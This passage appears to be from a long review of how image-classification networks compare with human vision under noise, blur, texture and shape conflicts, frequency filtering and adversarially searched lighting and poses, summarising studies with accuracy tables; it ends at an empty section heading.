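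The most frequent answers differed between networks and between alterations, and did not match the frequencies in ImageNet. The networks were therefore not falling back on the category most common in their training, which might be a sensible default when an image gives no useful information. Adding up the probabilities of the labels in each category may have contributed to some of the "dog" answers in 2018, because "dog" has more than a hundred labels and gains most when a network spreads its probabilities widely. It cannot explain the "bottle" answers, or the "dog" answers in 2017, when the researchers did not do this.

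The networks did not reliably become less certain as the pictures got worse. Geirhos and colleagues found that all three became more certain again at some of the higher strengths of uniform noise and eidolon distortion, and that ResNet-152 also did so under stronger blur. An operator therefore could not rely on a high probability to show that the picture was good enough.

The researchers also tested whether ResNet-50 would do better if it drew its answer at random according to its category probabilities, instead of always choosing the most probable category. They first flattened the probabilities until its answers were as varied as people's. At a noise width of 0.1, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people, so the problem was not just in how it chose an answer from the probabilities.

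People and networks made different mistakes even when their overall accuracy was the same. On ordinary colour photographs, people and VGG-16 confused much the same categories, although VGG-16 was better at telling cats from other animals, and people called 11.7% of the cats dogs. But when Geirhos and colleagues chose noise levels at which people and networks were equally accurate, human and machine confusions differed more as the task got harder. Dodge and Karam also found little correlation between human and machine errors in the dog experiment.

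### Training on one alteration and testing on another

The networks might have failed because their design could not handle altered pictures or because they had never been trained on any. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs of the 16 categories, about a fifth of ImageNet. They trained one version on ordinary colour photographs and eight others each on pictures with one type of alteration, at strengths drawn at random from those in the test.

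For each alteration, the table gives the accuracy of people, of the network trained on ordinary photographs, and of the network trained on that alteration.

| Test pictures | People | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on this alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.5% | 96.7% | – |
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Phase noise of up to 90 degrees | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
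| Blur, σ = 7 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| High-pass filter, σ = 0.7 | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Contrast of 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |

Each specialised network beat people on the alteration it was trained on, by between 9 and 43 percentage points, so the network design was evidently good enough for the task. Blurred pictures, for example, still contained the information needed to classify them despite people's low scores, since a network trained on them got 92.6% right.

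The ResNet-50 in the middle column does not represent the best networks of the time. It was trained on far fewer photographs than the three networks in the main comparison. At 5% contrast it trailed people by 34 points, while those three networks were only slightly worse than people.

Fine-tuning had improved Dodge and Karam's networks, but they had not overtaken people. The amount of training material may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Geirhos and colleagues. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on 250 photographs of dogs, and on 200 in the later experiment, whereas a fifth of ImageNet is about 240,000 photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also trained all the weights from scratch on altered pictures, rather than adjusting a network already trained on clean ones.

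The specialised networks usually did badly on alterations they had not been trained on. The clearest example involves two kinds of noise that both look like speckle to a person: uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on that noise but 10.2% on uniform noise. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on that noise but 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, about the 6.25% expected from guessing. Geirhos and colleagues did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper pictures, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about as well as they did with uniform noise.

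Training on one alteration sometimes raised accuracy on another and sometimes lowered it. The network trained on blurred pictures scored 46.6% on phase noise, twice as much as the network trained on ordinary photographs, and 39.8% at low contrast, three times as much. But it did worse on high-pass pictures, with 11.9% instead of 18.9%. Training on rotated pictures lowered accuracy on blurred ones from 21.1% to 8.3%. The network trained on uniform noise became good at recognising noisy pictures but scored only 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs.

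An obvious remedy is to train one network on many alterations. Geirhos and colleagues first combined uniform noise with one other kind of picture at a time. Accuracy rose, but these networks had also gone through the training pictures 200 times instead of 100. The same extra training raised the accuracy of a network trained on uniform noise alone from 80.3% to 89.8%, so the second kind of picture may have contributed little.

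They then trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, including ordinary photographs. One network was trained without salt-and-pepper noise and the other without uniform noise. Both scored between 71.5% and 95.9% on the kinds of picture they had trained on, but on the missing noise they scored 13.6% and 11.0% respectively. A single network could therefore learn many alterations at once, but this did not prepare it for a new one.

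Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on altered pictures could not solve the problem by itself, because the number of possible alterations is unlimited. They noted that people can recognise objects through a shower of confetti even if they have never seen one. The experiment supports this conclusion for the training they tried. It does not show whether a much larger and more varied collection would work better, since a lifetime of seeing differs from the eight kinds of picture in many ways besides the number of alterations.

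### Photographic negatives

A negative replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, so black becomes white and white becomes black. The contrast formula gives the same result when c is −1. Every edge keeps its position and its difference in brightness, but its bright and dark sides swap.

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained networks on ordinary images and found that the networks were significantly less accurate on negatives. They argued that negatives keep the structure and meaning of the originals and that people can classify them correctly. They suspected that the networks had not learned the general concept of each object.

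Experience with film negatives suggests that people can recognise many objects in them, but it does not provide a human accuracy figure to compare with the networks' scores. The opponent-colour experiment, which reversed the colours but not the brightness, offers a partial comparison. The networks recognised the objects about as well as people did. This suggests that reversing light and dark does more harm in a negative than changing the colours, although the two studies used different networks and images.

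## 2017 to 2026: explanations from texture and fine detail

Photographic negatives are an awkward test of what a network has learned, because people also find them harder to recognise than ordinary pictures. Jo and Bengio (2017) pointed this out in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* and looked for an alteration that would greatly change a picture's statistics but barely affect human recognition. They chose to remove some of the picture's spatial frequencies.

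Networks did very well on new photographs from a familiar collection but failed after changes that hardly trouble people. One hypothesis was that they learn superficial patterns that happen to correlate with the right label in both the training and the test photographs. Networks that rely on such patterns score well until an alteration destroys them. Later researchers proposed more specific versions of this idea, in which the pattern is texture, fine detail or small pieces of outline.

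### Removing frequencies that people can do without

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Setting some of these strengths to zero and recombining the remaining waves produces a filtered image. Jo and Bengio filtered two datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images this way: CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which shows digits from house numbers.

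Their low-pass filter kept waves that repeat up to 11 times across the picture for CIFAR-10, about 37% of all the waves, and up to 4.25 times for the house numbers, about 6%. A second filter removed about a tenth of the waves, chosen at random but the same for every picture. They trained a 200-layer network on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested each network on all three versions. The table gives the error rates.

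| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on unfiltered pictures made more than four times as many errors on low-pass pictures as on unfiltered ones. The network trained on randomly filtered pictures had the largest gap, 28 percentage points. A deeper network, with 92 layers, had much the same gaps. The pattern was similar for the house numbers, but the largest gap was only 7.9 points.

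The second row is the most informative. A network trained only on blurred pictures did almost as well on sharp pictures as one trained on them, so the low frequencies held nearly all the information the task required. The network trained on sharp pictures could have relied on low frequencies alone, but nothing in its training discouraged it from also using fine detail.

Jo and Bengio supported the claim about human recognition with example pictures rather than a test of people, so the experiment does not measure a human-machine gap. Like Dodge and Karam, they thought people's wider visual experience made a direct comparison unfair. Training the network on all three versions of the pictures almost closed the gap in its accuracy between them, but they doubted that this taught it anything deeper about the objects. They expected some other alteration to open a new gap, as Geirhos and colleagues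 found when they trained networks on several kinds of altered picture.

### A cat in elephant skin

In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), Robert Geirhos explained why he and his colleagues suspected that neural networks relied on texture. An object's shape remains recognizable under a lot of noise, but even a little noise distorts the local structure of the image. A network that relied on local structure would therefore fail at much lower noise levels than a person who relied on shape.

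To test this, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories from their earlier experiments. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" showed many bottles side by side.
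2. They replaced any picture that one of their four networks got wrong, so that each shape and each texture was recognisable to the networks on its own.
3. They combined an object with a texture by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image until a network's responses to it match the layout of the object photograph and the local statistics of the texture picture.
4. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left out of the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

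They then calculated each observer's shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

If an image shows a cat with elephant skin, the answer "cat" counts as a shape decision, "elephant" counts as a texture decision, and any other answer, such as "car", is excluded. An observer who chooses the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20 has a shape bias of 20/80, or 25%.

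When told to click on the object they saw, ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. Another ten people tried to ignore the shapes and report only the textures, but still showed a substantial shape bias.

These percentages count only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, so an observer can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time. The result also depends on how the images are made. The networks favoured texture less strongly when the researchers cut texture pictures to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer.

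### Training on restyled photographs

One possible cause was that networks can score well on ImageNet by using texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that classify a photograph from small patches, regardless of how the patches are arranged. Patches of 9 by 9 pixels contained enough information for a BagNet to include the right ImageNet label among its top five for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

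The researchers next repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The new texture gives no clue to the object, but the overall shape usually remains. They used a different style-transfer program from the one that made the conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the conflict test by learning one program's quirks. The BagNet's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0% on the restyled photographs, even though it had been trained on them, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

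Training on restyled photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Since the same design could learn to favour shape, the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The retrained network also had a top-five accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, but some of that ability may have come from its starting weights, which had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet.

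The restyled network came close to human accuracy on most of the alterations from the 2018 comparison, although it had not trained on any of them. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to recognising objects by shape. The exception was blur, which harmed the restyled network more than the ordinary one. They suggested that paintings contain too much high-frequency detail, and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

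Results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 types of image corruption, make the benefit of shape look less general. The table gives the error scores (lower is better).

| Training pictures | All 15 alterations | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 |
| Restyled | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 |

Training on restyled photographs alone made the network better at handling noise but much worse at handling blur and brightness, so the overall score hardly changed. Brightening a picture leaves shapes intact unless it overexposes them, so a preference for shape should have helped there. Training on both restyled and ordinary photographs worked better, but it also gave the network twice as many pictures and more variety. A later study by Mummadi and colleagues found that restyling can make networks more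 robust independently of its effect on their preference for shape.

### Why noise training can hurt in fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) asked why training networks on one kind of image alteration makes them better at handling some others and worse at handling the rest. They subtracted each original picture from its altered copy and measured the strength of the difference at each frequency.

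Natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Independent random noise is equally strong at all of them, so it overwhelms fine detail long before it hides broad patterns. A loss of contrast has the opposite character. Rearranging the contrast formula gives

new value − old value = (1 − c) × (0.5 − old value),

which is a faint negative of the photograph itself. The difference is therefore strongest at low frequencies, just as the photograph is. Fog also acts mainly on low frequencies, because it lays a smooth veil over the scene.

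Noise in the training pictures makes fine detail unreliable, so a network learns to rely more on broad patterns. This helps when an alteration damages fine detail but makes the network more vulnerable to one that disturbs broad patterns. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one network trained on noisy pictures and another trained with a low-pass filter applied to its input. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each alteration. Shot noise imitates camera sensor noise in dim light.

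| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

Both networks gained accuracy under noise and blur but lost accuracy in fog and at low contrast. The last column is the better evidence for the frequency explanation because the filter only removed high frequencies. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter had the reverse effect, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% at low contrast, but lowering it from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise.

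Networks can learn to classify images from whichever frequencies remain after filtering. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50% when the only remaining detail was so faint that people could barely see it. Fine detail therefore helps identify what is in an ordinary photograph, and training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using that detail.

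The explanation failed one important test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network's accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequency content were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the useful information in a photograph. Real fog and fog noise also differ in how their waves line up, which average strength does not measure.

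Training on a more varied mixture of alterations avoided most of the losses on fog and contrast, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to vary with its dataset, training method and architecture.

### How wide a band people and networks need

Yin and colleagues tested only networks, but Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used critical band masking to test both people and networks. The reasoning is that if noise at a particular frequency stops an observer from recognising a picture, the observer needed information at that frequency. Harvey Fletcher developed the method for research on hearing, and Solomon and Pelli later used it to study how people recognise letters.

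Subramanian and colleagues took 1,100 photographs from the usual 16 categories, removed the colour and reduced the contrast to 20%. They added noise restricted to a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest (for example, 20 to 40 cycles across the picture). They used seven bands, from coarse to fine, and four strengths of noise. For each band they found the strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, and they fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The width of the curve at half its height shows how wide a range of frequencies the observer is sensitive to.

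Averaged across 14 people, who had unlimited time to answer, the band was 1.00 octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. People need a similarly narrow band to recognise letters. This similarity surprised the researchers because photographs contain objects and features of many sizes. The 76 networks had bands from 2.30 octaves wide, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for a version of ResNet-50. The highest frequency was about five times the lowest for the transformer and 63 times for the ResNet-50.

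The networks' wider frequency band accounts well for their trouble with random noise, which covers all frequencies. Much of the noise falls outside the narrow band that people need, so it does them little harm, but more of it falls within the networks' band.

Networks with narrower bands also tended to have a higher shape bias. Band width accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and adding the band's centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. The texture and fine-detail explanations may therefore partly overlap, since texture is often fine detail. But this is a correlation among existing networks that also differed in architecture, size and training pictures, any of which could have affected both band width and shape bias.

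Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, but one of their own results complicates this. They compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the amount of adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes calculated to make it fail. More of this training made the network better at resisting such changes but widened its band. A narrow band may help against noise, but not every kind of robustness requires one.

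The method also measures at which frequencies noise impairs recognition, which is not quite the same as measuring which frequencies are sufficient for it. Wolff and colleagues later removed frequencies from the images themselves by blurring them at test time, which can give different results even for people.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected the conclusion of the cat-and-elephant experiment. Their basic objection was that it measured which cue wins when two disagree. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and a network may depend heavily on one that would lose such a contest. They also found three faults in the images and procedure:

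- The texture pictures contained more than texture. They kept colours and pieces of outline, so a "chair texture" could include recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. This gave the texture category a larger share of the picture, which matters for networks that add up local evidence.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

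Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to break up smaller parts too. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered by clicking on words instead of icons. The table gives the share of each observer's original accuracy that remained.

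| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

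With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy after smoothing but little more than a quarter after the finer shuffle. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that used only texture should have kept much more of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, rather than on texture.

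However, shuffling was the stronger treatment. By the researchers' own measures, on a separate set of photographs, smoothing with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these could themselves affect the networks.

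An experiment with more tiles suggests that unfamiliarity with shuffled pictures matters too. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) trained networks on shuffled pictures, then tested them on new pictures shuffled in the same way. ResNet-50 scored 85.0% on pictures cut into 256 tiles, compared with 86.2% on intact ones. The task had only ten categories, but the result shows that small tiles can contain enough information to tell objects apart. The networks in the other study may therefore have lost accuracy even though the shuffled pictures still contained useful information. The networks trained on shuffled pictures did better than 32 people on some kinds of shuffling and worse on others.

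Much of the texture account survives these criticisms. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the pictures were smoothed, while the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. Both saw the same pictures, so the unequal strength of the treatments does not explain this difference. The networks also lost more accuracy than people did when the tiles were moved. Both results fit the broader claim that networks depend more than people do on small-scale features.

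The narrower claim, that the features in question are textures, is weaker. Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, though they acknowledged that it contained local shapes. Burgert and colleagues would classify the outline of each bottle as shape.

The idea that convolutional networks inherently favour texture has the least support. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle, although the training methods included alterations that may resemble shuffling. The features that networks relied on also varied with the subject of their training images. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, which often distinguishes a field from a housing estate, and many trained on medical images relied more on colour.

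### Shading and attached shadows

Most tests of shape bias rely heavily on an object's outline, but light also reveals shape inside the outline. A ball and a flat disc can have the same outline, but people can tell them apart by their shading. In the PLOS ONE study *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and networks use this information in the same way.

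Researchers covered three-dimensional computer models of objects with the textures of other things. They rendered 120,000 images from many viewpoints, some with shading and attached shadows and others without. People and several networks then classified the objects by shape and by texture.

People were much better than every network at classifying by shape. The gap was largest when only the outer contour showed the shape, and smaller when the images included three-dimensional cues. The networks' preference for texture therefore came partly from testing them on images that left out much of the shape information.

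The added cues helped people mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, where the outline can be hard to interpret, but helped networks most at the usual angles. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern, like texture. This would matter when the lighting changes, because the shading shifts with the light while the object's structure stays the same.

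The results fit that interpretation but do not prove it. If a network's training photographs rarely showed a chair from below, it might fail on that view however it used shading. Testing networks trained equally on all viewpoints would help separate the two explanations.

Results for objects may not apply to faces. In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, Strehle and Tong used an adjustable three-dimensional face model to vary the shape and texture of faces separately. The network they tested had been trained on faces, where shape can distinguish people with similar skin, and its similarity judgments relied more on shape than on texture, much as people's did.

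### Which explanation predicts which failure

All these explanations predict that networks will do poorly on noisy pictures, so tests with noise do little to decide between them. Tests with blur are more useful. Training on restyled photographs made blur more damaging, when it should have helped if networks failed on blurred pictures because they relied more on texture than on shape. A dependence on high frequencies explains both the original weakness and the increase, since restyled photographs are full of sharp edges. It also explains why training on noisy pictures lowers accuracy in fog and at low contrast, which a reliance on texture does not. A dependence on local shape best explains the damage from shuffling tiles.

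None of these explanations shows why a network trained on uniform noise still performed near chance on salt-and-pepper noise in the 2018 experiments. Both kinds of noise change pixels independently, so each is, on average, equally strong at every frequency. Yin and colleagues found that noise training did transfer, raising accuracy on a similar black-and-white noise from 54% to 83%. The disagreement may be due to the different pictures and noise strengths the two teams used, but frequency content cannot explain it.

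The effect of moving a lamp is even harder to describe by frequency. Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a smooth, symmetrical object have brightness values of 80, 60, 40 and 20 with the lamp on the left, and 20, 40, 60 and 80 with the lamp on the right. A Fourier transform gives both rows the same strength at every frequency because they are mirror images. Only the positions of the waves differ, so measuring strength alone cannot distinguish the two lamp positions.

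Measuring the difference between the two pictures, as Yin and colleagues did for their alterations, would reveal a change. But the failure of fog noise shows that two alterations with the same frequency content can affect a network in opposite ways. The difference also depends on the object's shape, which was part of the illumination cones of 2001 but is missing from a list of frequencies.

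## 2018 to 2026: searching for lighting and colour changes that cause errors

A renderer is a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene. Because the description includes the object's shape, a renderer can show the same object under thousands of different lighting conditions. Researchers can choose the lighting themselves or have a second program search for lighting that makes a network mislabel the object.

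### Average and worst-case accuracy

Most of the experiments so far measured average accuracy, the share of correct answers across alterations that researchers chose in advance or at random. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a system gets right under every permitted alteration, so an image counts as a failure if even one alteration causes an error.

Suppose a network mislabels every photograph under 1% of lighting settings, and the harmful 1% differs from photograph to photograph. The network's average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Someone who tried 100 random settings on each photograph would find an error for about 63% of the photographs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A systematic search would usually need fewer attempts. It can still miss errors, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than measured.

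Average accuracy is the better measure for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but worst-case accuracy matters more when someone could benefit from an error or a single error could kill someone.

The studies below searched only for pictures that networks get wrong, so comparing networks with people on these pictures is unfair, as it was in Zhang's test of low-quality faces. People have worst cases too, but these studies did not look for them. If people recognise the objects, the pictures are still recognisable, but this does not show that people's worst-case accuracy is higher than the networks'.

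### Searching with a few numbers

A renderer can describe a lamp with only a few numbers, such as its position, size and colour. The search program changes these numbers slightly, renders the picture again and checks the probability the network gives to the correct label. It keeps the changes that lower this probability, and stops when the network's predicted label changes or the search reaches a limit.

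The program commonly chooses the next change in one of two ways. A differentiable renderer can calculate how each pixel changes with each number, so the program can find the direction that lowers the probability fastest. With an ordinary renderer, the program tries a batch of random variations and bases the next batch on the most successful ones.

A search that moves lamps has much less freedom than one that changes pixels, because moving a lamp changes how most of the object looks at once. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, measured the difference on rendered objects from 55 categories. The table gives the share of pictures for which their search found an error.

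| What the search could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 100% | 99.6% |
| The directions the surface faces | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Surface, lighting and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The lighting figures are low partly because Zeng and colleagues let no pixel value move by more than 18 steps out of 255, so that people would not notice the changes. Moving a lamp from one side of a face to the other, as Adini and colleagues did, would change many pixels by far more than that.

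### Unusual poses under three lights

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) compared the effects of lighting and pose. They rendered detailed three-dimensional models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception version 3, a network trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83.2% of pictures from ordinary viewpoints. When the researchers turned and moved the objects at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

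They repeated the random poses in bright, medium and dark light. For each object, they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two lighting settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points, whereas accuracy dropped by about 80 points from ordinary to random poses.

Pose mattered far more than lighting in this experiment, but it gives little evidence of how harmful lighting can be. Accuracy was already so close to zero that bad lighting could hardly lower it further, and 2.29 points is a large change relative to 3.09%. The main lamp also pointed straight down in all three settings, and only the brightness changed, which is easier to correct for than a change in direction. A test with ordinary poses and a moving lamp would be more informative.

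Alcorn and colleagues say that people can easily recognise many of the misclassified objects, but did not measure human accuracy. Some random poses put the object far from the camera, where it looks small, and people might also have trouble recognising it.

Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its median error rate on them from 99.7% to 6.7%, but the rate on seven new objects of the same kinds was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides, rather than how to recognise any bus from any side.

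In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) used more varied light. They rendered 272,000 pictures of 92 household objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting from dark to overexposed. They changed one property of the scene at a time and counted how many of a network's correct answers stayed correct, but did not search for the worst cases.

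Ruiz and colleagues compared Swin, a type of vision transformer, with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin did when the camera circled the object, which changes both the view and the direction of the light relative to the camera. Its lead was smaller when the object turned in front of a fixed camera. They took this as a sign that ConvNeXt is less affected by changes in lighting. However, a circling camera also changes the background, which could explain some of the difference.

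Larger networks trained on more pictures generally did better. The smallest ConvNeXt labelled 24.7% of all the pictures correctly, and the largest, which also had more training data, labelled 43.1% correctly. Their scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs were much closer, at 82.1% and 86.6%.

### Lighting from a differentiable renderer

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, limited how much the lighting could change rather than how much each pixel could change. They described the light with spherical harmonics, as Basri and Jacobs had, but used 49 patterns for each colour instead of nine. These patterns are smooth, so the search could not produce the fine speckle typical of searches over pixels.

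In one example, ResNet-101 gave a picture of a T-shirt an 86% probability of being a T-shirt. Under the lighting that the search found, this fell to 21%, and "miniskirt" came first with 28%. Liu and colleagues also found errors, though less easily, when they allowed only realistic skylight, which their model described with three numbers.

Of 5,000 lighting conditions that caused errors in a ResNet, 81.2% also did so in AlexNet, 65.0% in VGG and 43.5% in DenseNet. Lighting chosen to cause errors from one viewpoint also caused them from 29.4% of other viewpoints, and this rose to 64.2% when the lighting was chosen for five viewpoints. Small changes to the object's shape caused errors from only 3.6% of new viewpoints, even when the search had used five. Harmful lighting could therefore keep causing errors as a camera moves through a scene.

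Researchers tested whether training on lighting that causes errors helps networks classify real photographs. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and then photographed oranges under 500 patterns of light from a projector.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the orange photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 rendered pictures in random light | 40.4% |
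| With 100 rendered pictures in light found by the search | 65.8% |

Adding rendered pictures produced most of the gain, and choosing their lighting by search added another 25 points. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. Every photograph showed an orange, so the result may not apply to other objects, and a network that had simply become more likely to answer "orange" would also have scored higher.

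### Errors inside the training distribution

Earlier sections often traced failures to alterations missing from a network's training. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) asked in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* whether a search could find errors within the range of conditions the network had trained on. Answering this requires knowing that range exactly, which is impossible with photographs collected from the web.

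They therefore rendered their own training set of about half a million pictures, using 40 models of objects in each of 11 categories. All the objects had the same plain material and the background never changed, so neither gave any clue to the category. Ten numbers described the camera, including its position, direction and field of view. Each picture had one to four lamps, and 11 numbers described each lamp's position, direction, size and colour. The researchers drew the settings at random from fixed ranges and rendered every object under 1,000 combinations.

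Each search started from a new picture that the network had labelled correctly. It made small changes to either the lamps or the camera for up to 15 rounds, staying within the training ranges. The table gives each network's accuracy on new pictures of familiar objects, followed by the share of correctly labelled pictures for which the search found an error. The average change is given as a percentage of the settings' full range.

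| Network | Accuracy | Errors found by changing the light | Average change | Errors found by changing the camera | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 42% | 6.52% | 71% | 1.83% |
| ResNet-18, already trained on other pictures | 76% | 36% | 5.36% | 58% | 1.79% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 40% | 7.03% | 45% | 2.32% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 25% | 6.72% | 53% | 2.22% |
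| Vision transformer | 58% | 65% | 4.63% | 85% | 1.34% |
| DeiT | 63% | 51% | 4.54% | 85% | 1.27% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 55% | 4.49% | 86% | 1.22% |

DeiT is a vision transformer designed to train on less data, and the distilled version was also trained on another network's outputs. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are convolutional networks built to give the same output when an object moves sideways in the picture. The search still found many errors in them, because moving a camera through a scene changes more than the object's position in the picture.

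ResNet-18 has an average accuracy of 75% and an error rate of 42% under lighting changes, which implies a worst-case accuracy of about 44% (0.75 × 0.58). Under camera changes, its worst-case accuracy is about 22%. Each error rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting pictures, which gives a standard error of roughly three percentage points. The difference between 42% and 36% could therefore be chance, but the difference between 25% and 65% is too large for that.

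Even a change of 6.52% may be easy to see. The coordinates of the lamps ran from −8 to 8, so 6.52% of that range is about one unit, and the nearest lamps stood one unit from the centre of the scene. Moving a lamp sideways by one unit changes the direction of its light by 45 degrees at that distance, but by only about seven degrees if the lamp is eight units away. Nobody tested whether people noticed the changes or could still name the objects.

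### Why errors might lie so close to correct answers

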